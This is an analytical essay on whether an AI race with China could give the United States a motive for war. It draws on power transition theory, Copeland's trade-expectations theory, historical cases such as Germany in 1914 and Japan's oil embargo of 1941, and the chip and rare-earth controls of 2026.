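If Chinese AI pulled ahead of American AI, leaders in Washington would have less reason to fear for their government or, at first, their nuclear forces than the Chinese Communist Party would if American AI were ahead. They would be more likely to lose the country's leading position and the influence over other governments that comes with it. Some parts of that position would be affected much sooner than others. The speeds below are rough judgments.

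| Part of primacy | What the United States has in 2026 | How a Chinese AI lead could erode it | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alliances | Defence treaties with more than 30 countries | Allies doubt American protection and make their own deals with Beijing | Years, or weeks after a lost war |
| Reach in the western Pacific | A large fleet, with bases in Japan, South Korea and Guam | Chinese drones, missiles and hackers keep American forces at a distance | Weeks for software, years for weapons |
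| The dollar | Over half of the world's official currency reserves | Trade with a richer China moves into yuan | Decades |
| Control over technology supply | With its allies, most of the know-how behind advanced chips | China learns to make everything it now has to import | Years |
| Influence over rules | A leading role in technical standards, sanctions and export controls | Countries that run on Chinese technology adopt Chinese standards | Years |

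The dollar's role as the world's main currency is probably the safest of the advantages that come with American primacy. The American economy overtook Britain's in the early 1870s, but the pound remained the world's main currency until the First World War. Foreigners hold dollars partly because they can sell American government bonds at any time and take the money wherever they like. China restricts the movement of money across its borders, and better AI would not change that policy.

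American control over technology supply is more vulnerable. Anthropic expects advanced AI to shorten research in semiconductors, biotechnology and materials, so a lead in AI could become a lead in other technologies. China cannot yet buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and it struggles to make enough of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. If AI helped Chinese engineers solve both problems, Washington would lose its best means of slowing China. But the Dutch company ASML took about two decades to turn extreme ultraviolet light into a commercial machine, and AI would not speed up every stage of that work.

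Washington also needs its allies' help to enforce export controls. Paul Triolo argues in *A Costly Illusion of Control* (The Cairo Review, 2025) that the American controls of October 2022 dragged Japan and the Netherlands into a contest they had not chosen, and that both still object to parts of the controls. Overusing export controls could therefore weaken the alliances they depend on. A Chinese AI lead, by contrast, might frighten China's neighbours into closer cooperation with the United States.

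### Free models as exports

The United States could lose influence even if its AI stayed ahead. According to JPMorganChase, Washington is betting that the best models will bring a lasting strategic advantage, while Beijing is betting on wide adoption. Chinese companies offer cheap open-weight models that are good enough for many tasks, and export whole systems of Chinese technology. China hopes to gain data, influence over standards and leverage over the countries that come to rely on it.

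Once a company in Indonesia has a copy of a Chinese open-weight model, Beijing can't switch it off. Washington could order an American company to cut off a foreign customer, so a government that worries about dependence has a reason to prefer the Chinese model. Its answers may reflect the Chinese government's account of Taiwan's history, but users can retrain or replace the model within weeks.

China would gain more leverage by supplying data centres than by supplying models, because customers can't replace data centres as easily. But it has few chips to spare. Anthropic, which sells closed models, says that businesses have been slower to adopt open-weight models than the best closed ones, and that Chinese companies now seem to be keeping their best models closed. Closing them would give Beijing more control over foreign users but make the models less attractive to those users.

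### Taiwan

American military reach matters most around Taiwan, which Beijing claims and Washington helps to arm. The island is about 130 kilometres from the Chinese mainland at its closest, while the American bases on Guam are about 2,700 kilometres away. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, ran a war game of a Chinese invasion 24 times for a 2023 report. China failed to take the island in most of the runs, but the United States and Japan lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft. If even victory would bring losses that heavy, a moderate Chinese advantage might persuade a president to stay out.

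Anthropic reports that the Chinese army is buying commercial AI, including DeepSeek's models, to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support cyber attacks. It argues that a government can deploy a new AI capability in weeks. That is plausible for hacking the computers that manage American fuel and ammunition, but not for building new drones or landing ships. AI would also help the defenders find a fleet crossing open water.

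Losing Taiwan would damage several parts of American primacy. Japan and the Philippines would have to ask whether they could still rely on American promises, and the United States would lose access to the island's chip factories. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to end in war. Triolo worries that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI and depended on Taiwanese chips, it might attack the island when it otherwise would not have.

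### Theories of why declining leaders fight

Several theories hold that wars are especially likely when one leading state replaces another. In *World Politics* (1958), A.F.K. Organski described an international hierarchy in which the dominant state sets rules that suit some countries better than others. His power transition theory holds that the danger of war is greatest when a dissatisfied state matches the dominant one's power, because each can then hope to win. He expected the challenger to start the war. In *The War Ledger* (1980), Organski and Jacek Kugler found that the strongest states had fought major wars against each other only when one was overtaking another, though about half of these transitions were peaceful.

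Robert Gilpin's *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) argues that a dominant state's position becomes more expensive to defend as its share of the world's wealth shrinks. The state can raise more money, give up some commitments or attack the challenger. Gilpin thought preventive war was the most attractive option in principle, because it would remove the source of the problem.

In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), Dale Copeland argues that major wars usually begin with a state that has the strongest military but expects a steep decline it cannot prevent without war. The decline looks most certain when the rival has more people, land and industry to build on. Levy, in *Preventive War* (2011), explains why Copeland expects more danger when there are only two great powers. When there are several, a declining state can look for allies, and it has to worry that a war would leave it vulnerable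 to a third power.

The United States and China fit much of Copeland's description. They are far stronger than any other country, and the United States still has the stronger military, while China has four times as many people. To fit the description fully, American leaders would also have to expect a steep decline, but American AI is currently ahead.

All these theories have to assume something about what each state wants. H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-2* (2020), a discussion of Steve Chan's work, questions whether rising states necessarily want to change the international order and established ones to preserve it. The United States, for example, has broken with many of the trade rules it helped write.

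### Allison's sixteen cases

Graham Allison of Harvard made this argument famous as the "Thucydides trap", after the Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on the rise of Athens and the fear it caused in Sparta. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* lists 16 rivalries from the past 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one. Allison classifies 12 of them as ending in war. The exceptions are Portugal and Spain in the 1490s, Britain and the United States around 1900, the Cold War, and Germany's rise within Europe since 1990.

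Allison's 16 cases do not establish that the United States and China have a 75% chance of going to war. Even if the cases were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 93%, and they are not a random sample. Hanania's *The "Thucydides Trap" Does Not Explain Geopolitics* criticises Allison for biased selection, unclear definitions and leaving out other causes of war. Historians write more about rivalries that ended in war, so a list drawn from their work may well miss peaceful ones.

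Freedman (2017), reviewing Allison's *Destined for War*, doubts that fifteenth-century Portugal can teach us much about nuclear powers. Freedman also points out that the naval race between Britain and Germany was over before July 1914, and that the First World War grew out of a dispute between Austria-Hungary and Serbia.

Allison's cases also give little support to the claim that declining leaders start wars. In at least five of the 12 wars, the rising power attacked first. The Ottomans besieged Vienna in 1529, Sweden landed an army in Germany in 1630, Japan attacked the Russian fleet in 1904, Germany invaded Poland in 1939, and Japan bombed Pearl Harbor in 1941. The claim fits King Francis I of France better. He feared that the Habsburgs would encircle him and got his allies to invade their lands, but he was defeated and captured at Pavia in 1525.

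### What declining powers usually do

In *Graceful Decline?*, MacDonald and Parent (2011) found 18 cases since 1870 in which a great power fell in the ranking by share of world output and stayed down for at least five years. In 11 to 15 of these, the declining power retrenched, cutting its commitments to match its resources. War broke out near the time of the change in rank in only one to four.

The Belfer Center's *Resurrecting Retrenchment*, a policy brief on the same research, reports that declining powers raised military spending by 2.2% over five years, while other great powers raised it by 8.4%. Declining powers were also 26% less likely than the average great power to start a dispute, and Parent told the University of Notre Dame that "decline is one of the biggest causes of peace". Six of the 15 declining powers that retrenched later regained their old rank, but none of those that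 didn't retrench did.

Zelikow (2019), in *Decline or Renewal?*, a mostly favourable review of MacDonald and Parent's later book, objects that leaders react to the decline they perceive, which may not show up in output figures. The book's list of 16 cases leaves out Germany's fear of decline before 1914. It also leaves out China, whose leaders became more aggressive abroad during the famine of the Great Leap Forward but sought better relations with the United States after the chaos of the Cultural Revolution. Zelikow still expects that a list based on leaders' perceptions would support the main finding.

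A bigger problem for predicting American behaviour is that these cases provide very little evidence about leading states. The United States has had the largest economy of any great power since the early 1870s, and the book does not count it as having declined. Britain is therefore the only country on the list that could have lost first place. A government may find it much easier to accept falling from fourth to fifth than losing first place.

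### Germany in 1914

Germany had the strongest army in Europe in 1914 but expected to lose that advantage. Russia had announced a military programme the year before, and by 1917 its army was likely to outnumber Germany's by three to one. Germany planned to defeat France first and assumed that Russia would need six weeks to mobilise, but French-funded railways would let Russia do it in two. Levy notes that German generals were confident they could beat Russia alone for years to come, but not Russia and France together after 1917.

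Historians disagree about whether this fear caused the war. Fritz Fischer argued that German leaders wanted to fight Russia before it grew stronger and insisted only that Russia mobilise first, so that it would take the blame. The foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, later recalled that the army's chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, had urged him that spring to bring about a preventive war. Copeland also thinks Germany chose the war.

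Zelikow disagrees. He believes that in early July 1914 Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg was only trying to support an ally, and not very thoughtfully. Zelikow does quote the diary of Bethmann's aide Kurt Riezler, which describes the two men talking on the evening of 7 July about Russia's rapidly growing strength and Austria-Hungary's decay. Some historians suspect that Riezler rewrote the July entries later. At the end of the month, Bethmann also pressed Vienna to accept mediation, which fits poorly with Fischer's view, though Copeland thinks he was trying to shift the blame to Russia.

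Whichever account is right, German leaders feared more than a loss of rank. They expected to face an enemy with a much larger army on one border and that enemy's ally on another. The United States has a nuclear deterrent and is separated from China by an ocean, so Germany's example is better evidence about fear of military defeat than about fear of losing primacy.

### Britain's acceptance of American power

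Britain gave up a leading position to the United States without fighting, though war seemed possible at first. In January 1896, during a dispute over Venezuela's border, the prime minister, Lord Salisbury, wrote that a future war with America had become "something more than a possibility". The American navy's tonnage nearly tripled between 1900 and 1910, and by 1916 the American economy was larger than that of the entire British Empire.

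Britain then gave way on one issue after another, including territorial disputes, fishing rights and control of the future Panama Canal. The Admiralty quietly stopped counting the American fleet when it worked out how many battleships Britain needed. In 1904 its senior admiral called preparing for war with the United States "an utter waste of time", since Britain was certain to lose.

Salisbury regretted this. He believed that Britain could have reduced American power to "manageable proportions" by intervening in the American Civil War, and that it would not get a second chance. By 1900 a war with the United States looked unwinnable, and Britain faced more urgent threats closer to home.

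Britain reacted very differently to Germany than to the United States. Lord Selborne, the minister in charge of the navy, accepted in 1901 that the Americans could build a larger fleet than Britain's, and wrote that he would never quarrel with them if he could avoid it. A year later he was convinced that Germany was building its fleet for a war with Britain. Germany was much closer, and Selborne expected it to be hostile. The size of the challenge does not explain the different reactions, because the United States had a larger economy than Germany.

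Even then, Britain did not start a preventive war. It built more ships and moved closer to France and Russia. By Admiral John Fisher's own account, when he suggested destroying the German fleet in harbour, King Edward VII told him he must be mad.

### Democracy as a brake

Britain and the United States both had elected governments. Schweller argues in *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992) that declining authoritarian leaders have usually preferred preventive war but that no democracy has ever started one. Declining democracies have instead accommodated the challenger, formed defensive alliances or built up their own forces, depending on how the challenger was governed. Schweller counts only conflicts with at least 1,000 battle deaths as wars, which excludes limited air strikes such as Israel's on Osirak. He expects democracy to prevent attacks on strong opponents but not on weak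 ones.

The early Cold War fits this theory. The United States attacked neither the Soviet nor the Chinese bomb programme, and President Truman called preventive wars "weapons of dictators", as Scott Silverstone recounts in *The Ethical Limits to Preventive War* (2005).

In *Preventive War and Democratic Politics* (2008), Levy considers Schweller's claim too strong. Israel attacked Egypt in 1956 partly because Czech weapons were about to make Egypt much stronger. American leaders also used fear of Iraqi nuclear weapons to justify the wars of 1991 and 2003. Levy finds plausible the weaker claim that democracies are less free than other states to start preventive wars.

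Iraq was far weaker than the United States, so these examples don't show that a democracy would attack a rival as strong as China. But the lack of such attacks is only limited evidence that a democracy wouldn't, because few democracies have been in that position. Suppose democracies had gone through ten declines, each with the 6% to 22% chance of war that MacDonald and Parent found for all great powers. The chance that none of the ten led to war would be 8% to 56%, even if democracy made no difference. MacDonald and Parent also found that democracies and other states were about equally likely to retrench.

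### What would make the motive stronger

A war is a poor way to preserve primacy. The United States would risk losing the allies and trade that make its position valuable, and China could rebuild its data centres afterwards. Cutting back commitments abroad would do less damage and has sometimes worked. A country's rank also tends to slip gradually, so there is no particular day on which a president must choose between fighting and giving way.

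That would change if the decline were very fast. Levy suggests that leaders who don't know how far a rival will rise may judge by how fast it is rising, and that a rapid rise leaves less time to find allies or build weapons. MacDonald and Parent found that faster decline leads to more retrenchment and fewer disputes, but they studied countries that had already fallen behind, and a country that has lost much of its strength is in a poor position to fight. The danger is greater while a country is still strong but expects to fall quickly. If Washington believed that China was months away from superintelligence, it might have no time to retrench.

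A country that expects to recover its position has good reason to wait. In the mid-1930s, British leaders thought Germany's growing advantage would be temporary, and according to Levy this was the critical reason for appeasement. A lag in ordinary AI models also looks temporary, since companies have often caught up with each other. But American leaders might conclude that they could never catch up if they believed the first superintelligence would keep improving faster than any other.

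Leaders also have more reason to fight if they expect the rival to use its strength against them. Britain accepted American supremacy in the western hemisphere because it did not expect the Americans to attack the British Isles. American leaders would probably expect worse from a dominant China, especially in Taiwan. They would fear much more than the loss of primacy if they also thought Chinese AI would soon be able to find American submarines.

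Even a weak motive can be dangerous if leaders misjudge the risks. Levy cites evidence that people gamble more readily to avoid a loss than to make a gain, and that political leaders take excessive risks to keep what they have. Kennedy took such a risk over Cuba, but he could make a simple demand, that Khrushchev remove the missiles. An American president losing the AI race could not make such a simple demand about China's growing influence, but could demand that China lift a blockade of Taiwan.

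## Economic displacement, strangulation and war

A country can lose first place in the world economy without becoming poorer. British incomes kept rising for decades after the American economy overtook Britain's. A rival's superhuman AI would do more damage if it ruined a country's export industries, or if the country came to depend on supplies the rival could withhold.

### Poorer, or only poorer by comparison

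Suppose two economies start at the same size. AI raises one country's growth to 20% a year, while the other keeps growing at 3%.

| | Faster economy | Slower economy | Faster as a multiple of slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| After 5 years | 249 | 116 | 2.15 |
| After 10 years | 619 | 134 | 4.6 |

The slower country ends the decade a third richer, and its imports from the faster one have probably become cheaper. A government worried about its security will care more about the last column. If both countries spend 3% of their output on their armed forces, the faster one ends up with 4.6 times the other's military budget. To match it, the slower country would have to spend almost 14% of its output, about as much as the United States did at the height of the Korean War. Turning money into usable forces takes years, so the military danger would lag behind the growth.

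The gap would also be much smaller if the technology spread, because the large ratios in the table require the slower country to stay behind for a decade. If it reached 20% growth three years late, the faster economy would stay about 1.6 times as large. A delay of nine months, which is closer to the current lag between American and Chinese models, would leave the faster economy only 1.1 times as large.

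Losing export industries can make a country poorer in absolute terms. The economist Paul Samuelson showed in 2004 that this may happen when a trading partner gets better at making the goods the country exports. Export prices fall, and the country has to sell more to pay for the same imports. But the loss is limited by the share of output the country exports. The United States exports about 11% of its output. If Chinese AI halved the price of everything Americans sell abroad, they would lose at most about 5.5% of their income, provided the displaced workers found other jobs. China exports about 20% of its output, so the same shock would cost it up to 10%.

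Displaced workers do not always find other jobs. Economists have estimated that competition from Chinese imports eliminated at least two million American jobs between 1999 and 2011, and many of the towns that lost factories had not recovered a decade later. Anger over trade grew sharply in American politics, but the government responded with tariffs rather than war.

Dependence on foreign AI would be a different problem. A country whose companies rented all their AI from abroad would send part of its income to the supplier. It could probably afford that, but it would be in far more trouble if the supplier threatened to switch the AI off.

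### How fast could AI make an economy grow?

In an ordinary economy, adding machines without adding workers brings smaller and smaller gains, because somebody has to operate the machines. If AI and robots could do all the work, machines would supply the labor too, and an economy could grow as fast as it could build them. Suppose a dollar's worth of chips and robots produces 60 cents of output a year, their owners reinvest half of that, and a tenth of the equipment wears out each year. The stock of machines then grows by 20% a year, and so does output. AI that also improved the machines would raise growth further.

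Many AI researchers take acceleration on this scale seriously. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, cited by Rendall and colleagues, more than half thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

The main objection is that growth is limited by the work AI can't do. If every product needs two kinds of work in fixed proportions, and AI makes one of them free, people can all move to the other, but they then become the bottleneck. If AI took over half of all work, output could at most double, which would take less than four years at 20% annual growth. Sustaining that rate for a decade would require AI to take over about 84% of all work. Fixed proportions are a pessimistic assumption, since people buy more of what becomes cheap, but laying cables and testing drugs on patients will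 still take time.

Companies also need time to reorganise. In testimony to the US Senate, Rinehart (2026) described how factories before electrification used belts to run all their machinery from one central engine. Electric motors made a better layout possible, but owners had to redesign the factory to get it. AI could help with this kind of redesign, but companies would still have to move the machines.

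So far, AI has had little effect on the size of the American economy. Furman (2026), formerly President Obama's chief economist, estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* that companies now spend about $840 billion a year on data centres and the equipment inside them, or 2.5% of American output. Using the Federal Reserve's forecasting model, he estimates that the increase in this spending has raised output by only about 0.3%. The effect is small because companies import most of the equipment, and that spending becomes income for the countries that make it rather than adding to American output. The accompanying stock market boom brings the total increase in output to about 0.6%.

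Furman's simulation leaves out any gains in productivity, which he calls "debatable and not large". Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, also find small effects on productivity and jobs, and think the recent rise in productivity probably has older causes. Feng (2026) reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai that Furman expects AI to help raise annual productivity growth from 1.5% to about 2.5%, not to the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley imagine. One extra percentage point a year would make an economy about 10% larger after a decade than it would otherwise have been.

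Investors seem to expect more. Wachter and Wachter calculate in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the spending plans of the five largest American technology companies make sense if a boom multiplies productivity in the AI sector by about 2.7. If profits don't grow to match, the companies risk bankruptcy.

Today's figures are a poor guide to the effects of superhuman AI. Carollo and colleagues did most of their analysis by June 2026, when most firms used AI little or not at all, and the models have improved a great deal since. Still, the figures do not yet show that AI has opened an economic gap between the United States and China, so anyone who wanted to fight over such a gap would be acting on a forecast.

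### Expected trade and war

Commercial rivalry can cost a country no more than the export income it had, but economic strangulation can do damage worth many times the price of the missing goods. In 2024 the United States, with an economy of nearly $30 trillion, imported only about $170 million worth of rare-earth compounds and metals. Without magnets made from these elements, though, many factories could not finish cars or missiles.

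Scholars have long argued about whether this kind of dependence causes war. Liberals think trade keeps the peace because war would interrupt it. Realists, who think states care mainly about power and security, reply that trade makes states vulnerable and may tempt them to seize what they need. Jack Snyder's review essay *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict* finds considerable evidence for both claims.

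Dale Copeland tries to reconcile them in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015). He argues that leaders give more weight to the trade they expect in future than to the trade they have now. A state that depends on trade stays peaceful while its leaders expect to keep buying what they need. If they expect to lose access, they foresee decline and become more willing to fight.

A simple calculation shows why expectations can matter so much. Suppose a country gains 5 a year from trade, but losing that trade would cost it 30 because it has built its industry around imported fuel. If its leaders see a 5% chance of being cut off, the expected value of depending on trade is 3.25. If they see a 30% chance, it is minus 5.5, even though current trade may not have changed. The expected value turns negative once the risk passes about 14%.

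Copeland examined 40 periods of great-power politics between 1790 and 1991. According to Responsible Statecraft, he found that economic interdependence played a moderate to strong causal role in 30 of them. His cases include the American-Japanese conflict of 1941 and the end of the Cold War, when Soviet leaders hoped for Western trade and technology.

He also describes how a dependent state's fear of losing supplies can be self-fulfilling. The state may try to control more of the places its supplies come from, which its trading partners see as aggression and answer by restricting trade.

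The count of 30 out of 40 is weaker evidence than it sounds. One contributor to an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable agrees with Copeland that economics is central to world politics but has doubts about both his theory and his research design. Historians can rarely measure what leaders expected, and may be tempted to infer gloomy expectations from the fact that a country went to war. The 40 periods are also mostly times of conflict, so we can learn little from them about how often leaders with gloomy expectations stayed at peace. Trade restrictions are also often a response to aggression that has already begun.

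Hu (2021), writing in a Peking University journal, points out that Copeland's theory also assumes states want security above all, rather than welfare, social cohesion or honour. Japan's decision to go to war in 1941 is the best case for the theory, but honour played a large part in it too.

### Japan and American oil, 1941

Japan had been at war in China since 1937 and produced less than a tenth of the oil it used. About 80% of its imported oil came from the United States. Lehmann (2009) traces this dependence partly to American policy towards Britain and the Netherlands after the First World War. British and Dutch companies controlled the main alternative sources in Asia.

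Washington tightened its controls in stages. In 1940 it restricted aviation fuel and then banned exports of scrap iron. Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau and others wanted to cut off oil as well, according to CIMSEC, an American naval forum. Secretary of State Cordell Hull was more cautious, because the ambassador in Tokyo, Joseph Grew, warned that Japan might do something desperate. President Roosevelt seemed to agree with Grew. On 24 July 1941 he said publicly that if the United States had cut off the oil earlier, Japan would probably have gone to war for the oil of the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia.

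Japanese troops were then moving into southern Indochina, within reach of those oilfields. On 26 July Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the United States, and Britain and the Dutch government in exile imposed freezes of their own. Japan could still officially apply to buy some oil, but American officials never released the money to pay for it, and the shipments stopped. The Japanese government could not tell whether Roosevelt had intended a full embargo. Many historians believe that the officials went further than he had intended, but Lehmann argues that the embargo was deliberate.

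Japan had stockpiled oil to prepare for this. *The “Blood and Nukes for Oil” Wars*, a chapter of a book on China's future conflicts, puts the remaining stock in September at 50 million barrels and the navy's consumption at 2,900 barrels an hour. At that rate, about 25 million barrels a year, the navy alone would have used up the stock in just under two years, and the army, air forces and factories also needed oil.

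The navy's chief of staff, Admiral Osami Nagano, had given Emperor Hirohito a similar estimate at the end of July. He said the oil would last two years, or 18 months if Japan went to war, and concluded that Japan should strike soon. When the emperor asked whether he expected a great victory, Nagano replied that he wasn't sure Japan would win at all.

Besides running out of oil, Japan expected to lose naval strength relative to the United States. Its fleet was about 70% as strong as America's in late 1941, but the United States had ordered so many ships that planners in Tokyo expected the figure to fall to about 30% by 1944. Japan therefore faced a large and fast shift in power, and could predict roughly when it would happen.

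Japanese leaders could have restored normal trade with the United States by agreeing to its demand that they leave Indochina and China. But Japan had lost well over 100,000 soldiers in China, and the army minister, Hideki Tojo, argued in October that withdrawing would throw away everything they had fought for and endanger Japan's hold on Manchuria and Korea. Tojo became prime minister days later. In November he warned that Japan would become a third-class nation within two or three years if it did nothing.

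Japan could get oil by going to war and seizing the Dutch East Indies, whose wells its planners expected to yield about 2 million barrels in the first year of fighting and 28 million in the third. It attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor to gain time for the conquest. Few of Japan's leaders thought they could conquer the United States, whose economy was about five times as large. They hoped that Germany would win in Europe and that the Americans would tire of fighting and accept a settlement.

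Scott Sagan argues in *The Origins of the Pacific War* (1988) that this decision is often mistaken for an act of madness. Japan's leaders debated for months whether to submit or to fight a war they would probably lose, and both options were repugnant to them. Suppose they valued keeping the empire at 100, giving it up at 0, and losing a war at −10, only slightly worse than giving it up. War was then the better choice if the chance of winning was above 9%. If they had valued defeat at −200, war would have been the better choice only with a chance of winning above 67%.

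The second figure was much more accurate, since the war killed about three million Japanese people and left the country occupied and its cities in ruins. The reasoning of Japan's leaders may have been consistent and still have led to disaster, because they badly underestimated how much worse defeat could be than surrender. A leader considering war with a nuclear power in 2026 has less excuse for that mistake.

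Record (2009), in *Japan's Decision for War in 1941*, attributes the war to misjudgment on both sides. The Americans expected sanctions to deter Japan and underestimated the role of fear and honour in its decisions. The Japanese underestimated how determined an angry United States would be. Some of them also feared trouble at home. Hirohito said after Japan's defeat that vetoing the war could have led to a coup, though he had good reason to play down his own responsibility.

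Japan and the United States kept negotiating almost until war began. On 20 November Japan offered to pull back to northern Indochina in return for oil. Washington considered a three-month truce with limited deliveries but dropped the idea. When Hull repeated the demand for a full withdrawal on 26 November, Japan's carriers had already left port for Hawaii.

Japan needed so much oil largely because it was fighting a war of conquest, and it could have obtained more by stopping. Its leaders still felt trapped, because ending the embargo meant giving up the empire they were trying to protect. A modern embargo would most resemble Japan's case if it threatened a collapse by a known date and the target could end it only by making a concession its leaders considered as bad as defeat.

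### Losing markets to Germany and Japan

British manufacturers began losing markets to Germany in the late nineteenth century. In 1896 the journalist Ernest Williams published *Made in Germany*, which described British homes full of German toys, clothes and pencils. Germany had overtaken Britain in steel production a few years earlier, and by 1913 it made more than twice as much.

The timing of the 1914 war between Britain and Germany doesn't fit a war over markets. The panic about German goods peaked in the 1890s and had faded by the time the naval race became serious. By 1913 Britain was Germany's largest export market. Lloyd's of London insured many German merchant ships and would have had to pay for those the Royal Navy sank. In the last days before the war, leading London bankers pleaded for Britain to stay out. British ministers were much more worried about Germany defeating France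 and occupying Belgium than about trade, while German leaders feared Russia's growing army.

Fear of strangulation did more harm than commercial rivalry. Britain and Germany could tolerate losing customers to each other, but both depended on the same sea routes for food. Britain imported most of its wheat and could not let another navy control the seas around it. German admirals used the danger of a British blockade to justify building a large fleet. Britain imposed the blockade once the war started, and it contributed to hundreds of thousands of German deaths.

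Americans had similar fears about Japan in the 1980s. By the end of the decade, Japanese companies made most of the world's memory chips, and Intel had given up making them. In a 1989 poll, 68% of Americans considered Japan's economy a greater threat than the Soviet military. The politician Shintaro Ishihara suggested that Japan could upset the military balance by selling its chips to Moscow instead of Washington.

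The United States responded with economic policy, and the dispute never came close to war. It pressed Japan to limit its car exports and signed an agreement on semiconductors in 1986. When it decided that Japan had broken the agreement, it put 100% tariffs on $300 million of Japanese goods. It also funded joint research by American chip companies.

This is encouraging, but Japan was an easy rival to tolerate. It was a democracy that hosted tens of thousands of American troops and relied on the United States for its defence. Its growth also collapsed after 1990, so we don't know how Americans would have felt about falling into second place. China is not an ally, and AI might speed up its growth. The two rivalries show that lost markets are rarely a sufficient reason for war, but not how a government would react if it expected a hostile rival's economy to become several times larger than its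 own.

### Chips and rare earths in late 2026

The United States and China now each restrict something the other wants. In January 2026 Washington relaxed its export controls on Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip though no longer the best, and began to review applications case by case. Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reports that Washington approved exports of 879,000 advanced chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. Companies had asked to ship 3.4 million, so about a quarter were approved.

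Beijing then held back deliveries of Nvidia's H200 chips, and Nvidia stopped shipping them. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), around 600,000 H200s were held in Hong Kong in November because the Chinese government had not approved large-scale imports. Beijing wants Chinese companies to rely less on American technology, even though they are short of computing power.

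Japan would never have turned away American oil in 1941. Chinese leaders evidently think they can do without these chips, or that depending on them would be worse. Copeland's theory would predict this of leaders who expect a supplier to cut them off, except that they are building their own factories rather than seizing someone else's.

Washington has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent American chips abroad. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November, a data centre needs a licence for its advanced chips if it provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold in an official unit of processing performance, equivalent to roughly 760 H200s, a small fraction of what a leading AI developer uses. The rule also requires licences to export such chips to Indonesia,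 Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with exceptions for American companies. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that China threatened countermeasures.

China's strongest countermeasure is its control of rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in magnets, lasers and electronics. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes that China refines more than 90% of the world's supply. Since April 2025, exporters have needed a licence for each sale of seven of these metals, including the dysprosium and terbium in high-performance magnets. Ford had to close a Chicago car plant for a week that May because it was short of magnets.

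In October 2025 China announced much wider controls that covered even goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths, but it suspended them a month later as part of a truce with Washington. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that the suspension runs until 10 January 2027. China has also paused restrictions on gallium, germanium and other minerals bound for the United States until 27 January 2027, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026). The licensing rules of April 2025 remain in force, and American officials complained in September that deliveries were falling short, according to ChinaTechNews' *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026). The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November but did not resolve the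 disputes over chips and export controls.

The table compares both sets of controls with the oil embargo.

| | Oil to Japan, 1941 | AI chips to China, 2026 | Rare earths to the United States, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the supplier withholds | Almost everything | The best chips; it licenses some others | Some sales of seven elements |
| Effect of a complete cut-off | Ships and aircraft stop within two years | Existing chips keep working, but growth slows | Some factories stop within weeks or months |
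| Substitutes | Hardly any without conquest | Chinese chips, smuggled chips, more efficient models | New mines and refineries, recycling, other kinds of motor |
| What would end it | Leaving China and Indochina | Washington has set no fixed terms | Probably concessions on trade and chips |

Neither the United States nor China is strangling the other at present. Cutting off chips is a poor way to do so because, unlike the oil a ship burns, chips can be used for years. A complete ban would leave China with all the computing power it already has. Its existing services would keep running, but it would fall further behind the United States. Chinese leaders may still find that shift in power alarming, but it would not be a shortage that stops the country from functioning.

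A complete ban on rare earths would hurt sooner, because magnet makers keep limited stocks and refineries outside China take years to build. After China held back shipments during a dispute over islands in 2010, Japan took about a decade to cut its dependence on Chinese supplies from about 90% to about 60%. It financed an Australian mining company, recycled more and designed magnets that needed less dysprosium. The United States has a large mine in California, and the Pentagon bought a stake in the mine's owner in 2025, but the country still relies on China for much of the refining.

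A long ban would mean fewer new missiles and electric cars, at a time when American forces might want to replace weapons quickly. The United States could still feed itself and keep its existing forces running. Washington could probably end the ban by relaxing its own controls, a much smaller concession than the one Japan would have had to make.

Paul Triolo, writing in The Cairo Review, describes China's mineral bans as retaliation for the American chip controls. This resembles the trap in Copeland's theory, in which each restriction leads the other side to expect more. Both governments are spending heavily to become self-sufficient, and if they succeed, they will have less to fear from each other's controls. The period before then is more dangerous, because they expect to be cut off while they still depend on each other.

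### What an AI embargo would have to cut off

Denying a country superhuman AI would resemble the 1941 oil embargo on Japan only if the country had already rebuilt its economy and armed forces around a foreign AI and had no adequate substitute. If it had never had superhuman AI, its hospitals, banks and power stations would keep working as before.

Such a country would be more exposed than Japan was. Japan could store two years of oil, but a country cannot stockpile the output of an AI model that runs in a foreign data centre. The supplier could cut off access immediately. If a company had replaced its accountants and engineers with foreign AI, they might have moved on to other work by the time it needed them back.

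Neither the United States nor China is letting this happen, since each has capable models of its own. Downloaded open-weight models also work as a permanent stockpile. Smaller countries that rent all their AI from one of the two are much more vulnerable, but they could not start a world war over it.

Cyber defence could be an exception. If a rival's AI found flaws in a country's software faster than the country's own AI could repair them, the country would need access to equally good AI, and a delay of months could be too long. But the danger would then be military, and cheaper exports would not reduce it.

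An AI lead might also make older kinds of economic strangulation, such as naval blockade, easier. China imports about 70% of its oil, most of it by sea. If AI helped the US Navy track and stop every tanker while keeping its own ships safe, Beijing could face a threat much like the one Tokyo faced, but with oil reserves that would last months instead of years.

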